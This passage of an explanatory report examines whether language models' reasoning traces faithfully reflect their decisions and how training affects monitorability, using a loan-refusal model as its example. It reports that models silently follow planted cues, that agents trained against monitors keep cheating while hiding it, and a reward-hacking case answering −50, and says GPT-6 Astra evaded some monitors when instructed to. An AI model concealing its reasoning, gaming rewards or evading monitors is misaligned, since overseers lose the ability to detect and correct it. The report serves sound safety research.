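The researchers counted a trace as disclosing the influence only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models did this less often when the cue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and also less often when they had to infer the preference. Difficulty in reading the raw material doesn't seem to explain this, because the 11 models the researchers checked could usually identify the preference, and the difference remained when the cues were similarly clear.

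A low disclosure rate does little harm if the model rarely follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model follows it silently:

silent following = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − disclosure rate)

If a model follows the cue in half its answers and discloses it in 60% of those traces, it follows the cue silently in 20% of all runs. Every model did worse with tool results on this measure too, by 3 to 21 points.

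Instructing models to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without saying so, so the narrower gap didn't mean better explanations. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably help either. A lender should therefore plant the test opinion wherever real opinions reach its model, even if it has instructed the model to cite sources.

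How hard a cue is to use also matters. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, all eleven models silently followed simple cues more often than chance. With complex cues, which take some working out, there was little silent following beyond chance, except in one model, where the excess was 17 points. This is encouraging for people who monitor traces for elaborate misbehaviour, but less so for the loan applicant, because an underwriter's one-line opinion is a very simple cue.

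### Contradictions that nobody planted

Critics can fairly call planted cues artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting cues. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", so a model that gave the same answer to both had to be wrong about one of them.

One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no again, explaining that "south" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts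 and to the second in 126 of 200. Either explanation might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the answers were partly due to a leaning towards "no", which neither explanation mentions.

The study covered 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that whole group of questions, and its errors went in the same direction. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Earlier versions of the paper gave 3.2% to 19.6%, before the researchers removed many ambiguous questions.

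These rates aren't comparable with the far higher rates in hint tests, which include only cases where the cue changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the pairs, including the many on which the model had no trouble. Their method also can't show what happens inside the model. Reversing a question might lead the model to recall different facts, so that it honestly reasons from a wrong date or location. But faulty recall doesn't explain the cases, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, in which the argument changed without a biased change in the facts.

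The same paper examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem was to find the whole numbers *n* for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried a single case for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more. The conclusion was right, but the text contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the model that step in a fresh conversation, it classified the step as invalid.

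A lender could test its model with reversed questions, asking whether applicant A is more likely to default than applicant B, and then whether B is more likely to default than A. If the model answers yes to both, at least one set of reasons supports a wrong conclusion. The test needs no planted opinion, but it cannot detect a bias that the model applies consistently.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

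Researchers disagree about what these results mean. Barez and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". Most of their evidence concerns sufficiency. Besides the hint tests, they describe a trigonometry problem with an added hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards to produce the intermediate value it needed, 0.8. Researchers could therefore see that the model had worked in the opposite direction from its written steps, rather than having to infer a problem from its failure to mention the hint. The claim that chains of thought aren't necessary is easier to accept, since a short list of printed rules explains its own predictions without one.

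They also worry about how people use these traces. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and found that 21.7% relied on the trace as a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

Zaman and Srivastava, replying to an earlier version of that paper, argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A short text has to leave out most of what a network does, so not mentioning a professor may be like any other omission in a summary. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the explanations for swayed answers left out the cue. They then looked for signs that these explanations still reflected the model's reasoning.

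One approach was to ask again. If a model produces *n* swayed answers to a question and *c* of the explanations mention the cue, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen explanations mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 5 mentions in 20 explanations, a single explanation has a 25% chance of mentioning the cue, and a set of four has a 72% chance. In the experiments, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 explanations when the cue was a professor's opinion. The other two stayed below 50%, and for cues hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, extra attempts hardly helped any of the three.

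The rise by itself proves little, because anything that sometimes happens in one try is more likely to happen at least once in sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava rely more on the contrast between cues, which suggests that these models can state some influences but not others. This contrast is useful to a researcher, but a refused applicant gets only one letter, so the 25% figure is the relevant one for her.

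Their other evidence is stronger. They gave a model the original question, without the cue, together with a trace that it had written under the cue's influence but that didn't mention it. They then measured

indirect effect = P(cued answer | original question, cued trace) − P(cued answer | original question, original trace)

When the cue was the professor's opinion, the effect differed clearly from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. Some of the cue's influence reached the answer through the traces, so they weren't merely justifications added afterwards. Many of these explanations also counted as faithful under other tests that alter the trace, which the next section covers.

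However, a trace can carry an influence without revealing it. Suppose the underwriter's opinion leads the lender's model to dwell on the applicant's steady income, and this passage then lowers the estimate. A reader would see the passage that affected the result, but not that the underwriter's opinion had led the model to emphasise income.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues treat some omissions as a loss of detail rather than a falsehood, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. They disagree about how much it matters when a chain of thought leaves out a factor that changed the answer. Barez and colleagues answer the criticism in one sentence, saying that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk, which doesn't really address the argument that the test measures something else.

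The hint test keeps only cases in which the answer changed when the cue was added, so the cue decided the outcome except where the answer changed by chance. American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, and a letter that omits the deciding reason fails that duty whether we call it incomplete or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava have the stronger case when an explanation leaves out a dozen minor influences.

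Barez and colleagues point out that a high mention rate for one factor doesn't show that the explanation includes every other important factor. A model's explanations might mention the underwriter every time and never mention the applicant's postcode. The lender would have to test the postcode separately, by changing it in otherwise identical files and reading the reasons whenever the decision changed.

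## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

In a hint test, researchers change the question and check whether the explanation mentions the change. They can also leave the question alone, edit the reasoning trace and see whether the answer changes. In the loan case, the trace gave the applicant's existing debt payments as 1,260 a month. If someone changes that figure to 260 and the estimate stays at 31%, the estimate may never have depended on that line, even if the line looks sensible.

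### Four ways to change a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 reasoning traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

| Test | What the researchers did | What it can reveal |
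|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer | An answer that was fixed before the trace ended |
| Error insertion | Replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue | Steps that the model ignores |
| Paraphrase | Had a language model reword the start of the trace, then let the tested model continue | Information hidden in the choice of words |
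| Filler | Replaced the whole trace with dots | A benefit that comes only from extra computing steps |

The trace's influence varied widely between tasks. It changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A trace could influence the answer without improving accuracy much. On a set of logic questions, it had more influence than on any other task except algebra, but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

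Dots didn't improve accuracy and rewording the trace hardly reduced it, so neither extra computing steps nor a hidden code seems to explain why traces helped this model. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate experiment with addition problems, models depended less on the trace as they got larger and as the sums got easier, presumably because they could do the sums without it.

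Lanham and colleagues don't treat any of these tests as conclusive, because they had no independent record of how the model reasoned. The stated reasons can also be true even if the answer was fixed early. For example, the lender's model might work out the debt ratio internally, reach a refusal and then correctly write that debt was the reason. A truncation test would still show that the trace made no difference to the answer.

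These tests also give different results from hint tests. Zaman and Srivastava replaced traces that had failed to mention a cue with filler dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and for one small Llama model 60% did. They also ran an unlearning test, which adjusts a model's parameters until it has lost one reasoning step and then checks whether its answer changes. For the same Llama model, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer. A small Gemma model did better on the filler test and worse on the unlearning test, so even tests for dependence give conflicting results.

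### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) combines these ideas in a single scheme, in which information from the question should reach the answer only through the trace. The paper splits this requirement into three properties. As before, *x* is the question, *t* the trace and *y* the answer.

A trace is **sufficient** if it settles the answer. To measure this, the researchers give the trace to a second model and calculate how uncertain that model is about the answer, using the entropy

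H(y | t) = −Σ p(y | t) log₂ p(y | t)

Lower entropy is better. The entropy is 1 bit if the second model gives approval and refusal equal probability, and about 0.29 bits if it gives one of them 95%.

A trace is **complete** if, once we have it, the question tells us almost nothing more about the answer. Formally, the conditional mutual information I(x; y | t) is close to zero. Jia and colleagues block the part of the network that produces the answer from looking directly at the question, then measure how far the answer's probabilities move:

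D = Σ p(y | x, t) log₂ [ p(y | x, t) / p(y | t) ]

Suppose the lender's model approves an application with 90% probability when it can use both the file and the trace, but with only 60% when it can use only the trace. Then D is about 0.33 bits. Something in the file, perhaps an earlier underwriter's opinion, has raised the chance of approval without passing through the trace. The block is incomplete, though, because the network had access to the file when it computed its internal numbers for each word of the trace. Those numbers can carry information from the file that isn't in the words.

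A trace is **necessary** if changing it changes the answer, which truncation and error insertion test. The measure of necessity blocks access to the trace instead of the input, so p(y | x) replaces p(y | t) in the formula, and a higher value is better.

Jia and colleagues also measure completeness and necessity with gradients, which show how strongly a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the answer. If the question accounts for 30% of the answer's total sensitivity and the trace for 60%, the completeness score is 0.3 (lower is better) and the necessity score is 0.6 (higher is better).

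A trace may contain everything needed to work out the answer while the model ignores it, which makes the trace sufficient but not necessary. If the model relies on the trace but also on an opinion that the trace leaves out, the trace is necessary but incomplete.

To check the measures, the researchers compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The entropy and gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The necessity measure based on blocking the trace ranked the two models in the wrong order, and the matching completeness measure became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer. This is weak evidence even for the measures that ranked the models correctly, since each had an even chance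 of doing so by luck. The comparison also relied on a hint test, which Zaman and Srivastava think measures something else. The gradient measures also need access to the network's internal numbers.

### Thirty changed decisions out of 100

Suppose the lender takes 100 refused applications in which heavy debt appears early in the trace. In each trace, it divides the debt payments by about five, deletes everything after that line and lets the model continue. The decision changes in 30 cases.

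A few of the 30 changes may be due to chance. If 4 decisions in 100 change when the lender reruns the model from the same point with the correct figure, the error accounts for about 26 of the 30. As with the hint test, the lender should compare the estimates as well as the decisions.

The 70 unchanged decisions are harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the step. It may have noticed that the figure didn't match the file and repaired it, which is what the lender would want it to do. Or the trace may have contained another route to the same decision, such as late payments that were enough for a refusal on their own. The lender can separate these by reading the continuations, then corrupting the other main reason as well, and finally removing the trace altogether. The results might look like this:

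| Result | Cases | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The continuation goes back to the correct debt figure | 20 | The model repaired the error |
| The decision changes once the late payments are wrong too | 15 | The trace contained another route to a refusal |
| The decision stays the same even with no trace | 30 | The model can decide from the file alone and may have ignored the step |
| The decision changes only when the whole trace is gone | 5 | Some other part of the trace mattered |

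The 30 cases in the third row remain ambiguous. The model can reach the decision in these cases without a written trace, but it may still have relied on the trace when it had one.

### Harder tasks make the trace matter more

Jia and Mu (2026) ran this kind of experiment on a large scale in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took traces that led to correct answers, corrupted one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the error to a wrong answer.

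| Model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MMLU (academic subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's and Llama's answers depended more on the trace in tasks that were harder for them. The kind of error doesn't explain this. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, Gemma followed 3.9% of the errors in school arithmetic but 64.5% in a harder set of multi-step sums. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The DeepSeek model followed fewer errors overall, possibly because it was trained to check its own work.

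Across all the Gemma tests, the model followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the trace, but only 22.5% of those placed three-quarters of the way through. A lender that corrupts only late steps will therefore tend to find less dependence on the written steps than one that also corrupts early steps.

Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. Two people checked 500 continuations and agreed with each other every time on whether the model had followed the error. But in a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, they found that the model had followed the error in 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels, partly because the scoring software had misread some answers. The rate was still highest on the harder tasks. The distinction between ignoring an error and repairing it was much less reliable. Among continuations that hadn't followed the error, the share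 that a language-model judge classed as ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions. Reports of how often a model "corrects itself" should include those instructions.

Jia and Mu see a dilemma for people who monitor traces. On easy tasks the trace gives little evidence of where the answer came from, and on hard tasks the model follows its own mistakes. The second problem is less serious for the loan applicant, because a reviewer could find a mistake that appears in the trace and drives the decision.

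### Settling on an answer early

Reading a network's internal numbers can help with cases like the ambiguous 30. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through a trace:

- A probe, which is a small program trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal numbers.
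- Forced answering, which cuts the trace off and makes the model answer at once.
- A monitor, which is another language model that reads the text so far and judges whether it has settled on an answer.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering could often predict the answer from the start, well before the monitor could. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers summarised this as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

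In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step onwards. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe was already above 90% when the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, and the model then went through all four options three times. On a Python question, by contrast, the model first leaned towards an answer that would have been right for Python 2, noted at step 38 that the question was about Python 3, and switched. The probe's prediction switched at about the same time.

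This suggests that a change of mind in a trace is sometimes real. Boppana and colleagues write that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but their figures for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU show a smaller difference than that phrase implies. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was consistently confident and 4.5% in the others. They also found no reliable link between when a model wrote that it was reconsidering and when the probe's prediction moved.

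A probe shows that information about the answer is present, not that the model has decided on it. The model could still be checking an answer it already favours. But forcing the model to answer early on MMLU often produced the same final answer, so it could usually have stopped there. If the lender's model behaves this way on routine applications, its paragraphs about income and debt may describe a decision it made before writing them.

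### Which steps matter and which ones look important

A reviewer with a long trace has to decide which lines to check. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by rerunning the model. They started it 50 times from the point just before a step and 50 times from the point just after, then compared how often it reached its original answer:

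importance = P(original answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(original answer | trace before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important on the page. The first said that it had perhaps made an error in the problem setup and would check again, which changed nothing. Later, the second said that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability of the model's final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

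In the main test set, only about 1.8% of the steps written by a small Qwen model clearly shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to find these steps by reading the text. The best model's score was about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for this task did better, but mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked as most important, 55% to 60% were correct picks in traces with wrong answers, compared with only 8% to 16% in traces with right answers. The readers in this study were all language models, so it didn't measure how well a loan officer would do.

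The researchers also added an opinion to questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. The share of traces with at least one step that affected the answer fell from 58% to 15%, because the model was already set to give the suggested answer. An underwriter's opinion in a loan file could likewise make the trace irrelevant to the model's answer.

This measure can give a step no importance even if the argument depends on it. The conclusion may depend on the 42% debt ratio, but if the model would work out that ratio on every run, writing it down doesn't change the odds of the answer. The measure also takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 200 steps needs about 10,000 reruns.

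### How reliable the tests are

Researchers need traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful to check whether a test detects unfaithful ones. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used 1,303 human-labelled traces. They scored each test by the chance that it ranks a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

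When the model's answer was right, several automatic measures detected unfaithful traces somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.63 to 0.67. When the answer was wrong, none of them detectably beat chance, and 69% of the unfaithful traces had wrong answers (about 52% in an earlier version of the data). Flagging a trace as unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong scored 0.696 overall, at least as well as any of these measures. GPT-4o-mini, judging the traces, scored 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

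The most worrying result came from a score that deletes one step at a time and treats a trace as more faithful if the deletions change the answer's probability more. It came out at 0.349, clearly worse than guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while a model that has built an argument for an answer it was given can't do this as easily, so its trace looks more faithful. Two of the three measures that beat chance on right answers did so only when the researchers reversed the scores, treating traces that looked more faithful as less faithful.

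The human labels are also questionable, because the labellers could read the trace but couldn't see inside the model, so they may partly have judged whether the reasoning was plausible. The deletion score also ran opposite to the labels on a second set of traces, which were labelled by whether a hint had changed the answer. However, the "genuine" traces in that set came from problems the model could already solve, where deleting a step should matter least.

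*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests faithfulness measures without human labels by editing facts stored in models. For example, one model is edited to identify Rihanna as a researcher and another to identify her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "No, she is a researcher" is faithful only for the first. Each of the seven measures tested, including all four from Lanham and colleagues, often did no better than random choice. Measures that recorded how far the answer's probability moved did better than those that recorded only whether the answer changed, which is another reason for the lender to compare estimates.

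*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly better results for the truncation test, which averaged about 61% on five datasets with a Qwen3 model, where guessing would give 50%. A method that reads the model's internal numbers averaged 75%, but it has to be trained on labelled examples. None of these results would justify calling a single applicant's explanation faithful because it passed one test.

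### What to run first

The lender should start with truncation, because it takes little work and nobody has to write convincing errors. The test needs a model that exposes its trace and can resume from an edited one, which some rented models don't allow. The lender can rerun a few hundred applications unchanged to measure how much the estimates vary by chance, then ask for the estimate with no trace, a quarter of it, half of it, and all but the conclusion. If the estimates hardly change, the lender has no evidence that the trace produces the model's decisions, and it should not send applicants reasons taken from the trace unless it has other support for them.

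If the estimates do change, inserting errors into the trace can show which facts they depend on. The lender should introduce errors into debts, income and late payments separately, both early and late in the trace, and include difficult applications near the 25% limit as well as easy ones. As a last check, the lender can reword the trace without changing the facts. If an estimate changes, it depends on something other than the stated facts.

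If a model passes all of these tests, its estimates tend to depend on what it writes. It could still be using the applicant's postcode without writing it down, so the lender also needs the hint tests and the separate postcode check. The written steps could also be wrong, or a poor reason for refusing anyone. The letter to the applicant needs its own test.

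## How training changes the honesty and readability of reasoning traces

A lender that has tested its model's reasoning traces will have to retest them when the supplier releases a new version, because further training can change what a model writes before it answers. Researchers study these changes under the term monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The monitor is often a second language model that reads the first one's trace, actions or both.

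Monitorability differs slightly from faithfulness. A monitor looking for cheating needs only some sign of it, so a trace could be useful to the monitor and still omit the reason for refusing a loan. Most of this research concerns AI agents that might misbehave, but it also matters to a lender that takes its stated reasons from a trace, because the same training produces the traces in both cases.

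### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest version, the program checks only the final answer. A polite or persuasive tone in the trace doesn't raise the score, so training reinforces whatever written steps help the model get the answer right.

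In their July 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues saw this as an opportunity for AI safety. When someone prompts an ordinary language model to think aloud, its steps are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. A reasoning model uses its trace as working space, so a reader has a better chance of seeing how it tackles a problem. But Korbak and colleagues warned that this opportunity might be fragile, and they asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

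Early measurements were encouraging. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that monitorability improved as models wrote longer traces, and that monitors that read the trace did far better than those that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI scored monitorability by multiplying the share of bad cases the monitor caught by the share of good cases it correctly cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

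Rewarding only a model's answers doesn't always improve its reasoning traces. Earlier work had described better monitorability as a "free gift" that appears early in this training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested several model families and found that the improvement depended strongly on the training data, including its diversity.

Training can also make traces less candid. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens, even when the program that gives the rewards has no access to the trace. Suppose a lender rewards its model for refusal letters that sound fair. First, the model may generalise from the letters and start writing fair-sounding traces as well. Second, because the trace comes before the letter and influences it, a fair-sounding trace makes a fair-sounding letter more likely, and the reward for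 the letter then reinforces the trace. The paper proposes a mitigation for each, and together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

### Rewarding traces that look good

A developer could have a monitor check each trace during training and penalise any sign of cheating. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved. Agents given too much of it still cheated often but no longer revealed it in their traces.

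Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reproduced the problem on a small scale. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems, using a scoring program deliberately designed to accept any negative number as correct. The model also earned a reward when a monitor found nothing suspicious in its trace. On a problem about melting snowballs, where the right answer was 1/5, the trained model wrote a normal-looking trace that arrived at 1/2, then gave −50 as its answer. The monitor classified the trace as genuine, although its readable reasoning did not explain the answer.

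Developers can also grade reasoning traces by accident. OpenAI aims not to reward or penalise traces during reinforcement learning, but discovered that it had done so in some of its training. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the incident would otherwise have caused the reviewer.

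### Reasoning without written steps

Models tend to depend more on their reasoning traces in harder tasks, partly because a network can do only a limited number of successive calculations before it produces the next token. A network that can do more of them per token doesn't have to write out as much of its reasoning.

The design of the network affects this limit. Most language models are transformers, which pass each token once through a fixed stack of layers. A looped transformer passes each token through some of the layers several times. In a 60-layer network, running a block of 20 layers four times instead of once raises the number of successive steps from 60 to 120, and the extra steps produce no text to read.

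Estimating one applicant's chance of default from a short file probably takes few successive steps. Models may therefore stop relying on reasoning traces for such tasks first, while still needing to write out their work for a proof or a long piece of software.

### From little control to much more

A model could also make its trace less informative if it could control what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested 13 models for this ability by adding an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase letters or avoiding certain words, to more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in the trace that they were failing to follow the instruction, but still did not follow it afterwards.

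Larger models were somewhat better at controlling their traces, and models that reasoned for longer were worse. In one small open-weight model, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced the success rate by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that control over traces was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time, but didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. Writing a trace in lowercase is also only a proxy for concealing something important in it.

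OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning trace and was less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, monitors missed some of its misbehaviour. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning within ordinary, unrelated text. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

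OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The time horizon in the first row of the table measures the difficulty of the competition mathematics problems that a model solves half the time without writing any steps. The last row comes from OpenAI's own tests.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon for mathematics without written steps | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
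| Followed an instruction about the trace (UK institute's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Followed an instruction about the trace (OpenAI's test, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The two tests of control give very different figures for the same model, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it, but both show a large increase. The time horizon is less certain because Astra may have seen some of the problems during training. The institute had limited time, did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

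Two other findings matter more to someone who has to explain a decision. Astra's traces are generally understandable, but they are more compressed than its predecessors' and contain more unclear phrases. The institute also relied on the reasoning summaries OpenAI supplies to users, and up to 80% of these were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. A lender planning to base its letters on such summaries would need to check that it receives them.

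*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI researchers attributed the decline to Astra's greater intelligence, not to its architecture or to direct pressure on the traces. Some outside critics doubted that this fully explained it, because the decline was steeper than the trend in earlier models.

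### Better pretraining and the wider trend

In November 2026 OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes. Part of the answer lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ]

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the test text. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a model that always gave it one in five would have a perplexity of 5.

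OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity or certain architectural changes could reason better without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent.

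This is worse than a mistake in training, because a developer can stop grading traces, but lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining. The finding about reinforcement learning also seems to conflict with the March result, in which reinforcement learning sharply reduced control. Both may be right, since the March result came from a small model trained on mathematics, and the effect could depend on the model and the kind of training.

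*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. It cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer and argues that such designs can add to the effect. It asks every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without a reasoning trace.

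Both OpenAI and the UK institute have reported this decline. In May 2026 the institute published Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' (2026) *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* reported on the institute's tests of leading models before release. It found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

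For a lender, a test result therefore applies to only one version of a model. Suppliers don't yet publish enough to replace the lender's own tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to disclose four indicators: how natural their traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the trace improves detection. It audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none disclosed all four. The reports that the EU's code of practice requires go to a regulator, so they don't fill this gap for customers.

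### Rewarding traces that carry information about the answer

Some researchers think developers can train models to write more informative traces. The method that Anwar and colleagues propose needs neither a monitor nor human labels. It rewards mutual information between the trace *t* and the answer *y*, given the question *x*, written I(t; y | x). This measures how much the trace tells us about the answer beyond what we could predict from the question. To estimate it, the developer has the model write *K* traces for the same question and calculates

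reward = ln p(y | x, t) − ln [ (1/K) Σₖ p(y | x, tₖ) ]

The first term is high if the answer is likely after the model's own trace. The second term subtracts the same answer's average likelihood across the whole group of traces.

Suppose the loan model writes four traces for one application and refuses the applicant after the first. The probability of refusal is 0.9 after that trace and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 after the others, an average of 0.5. The reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability were 0.9 after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because the choice of trace would make no difference. Anwar and colleagues used 16 traces per question in their experiments, capped the reward, and added it to the reward for a correct answer.

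In the snowball problem, a model trained this way reached 1/2 in its trace and also answered 1/2, which is still wrong, but a reader could find the mistake. An October 2026 paper by the same group applied the method as a separate stage at the end of training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) summarises the results. The researchers first made traces less monitorable in three ways: compressing them, training the model against a monitor, and training it on artificial documents. The method improved monitorability in all three cases. In models whose traces had not been degraded, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the trace more relevant to the answer.

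These results are promising, but the researchers had caused the damage themselves, so we can't assume the method would reverse a decline like Astra's. A model could also earn the reward by copying the answer into the trace without explaining anything. Anwar and colleagues didn't observe this, and suggest the reason is that the model usually hasn't settled on the full answer when it writes the trace.

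A more basic limit is that a trace can predict an answer without naming its cause. Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace must carry some information about the answer to help a monitor, but that this isn't enough. They note that a justification written after the fact can carry such information too. Their theory covers properties that someone could judge from the question and answer, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. It doesn't cover whether the applicant's postcode caused her refusal, which can't be judged that way. A trace that gives her debts as the reason could predict the refusal perfectly and earn a high reward, even if her postcode caused it.

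### Predicting what the model would do next time

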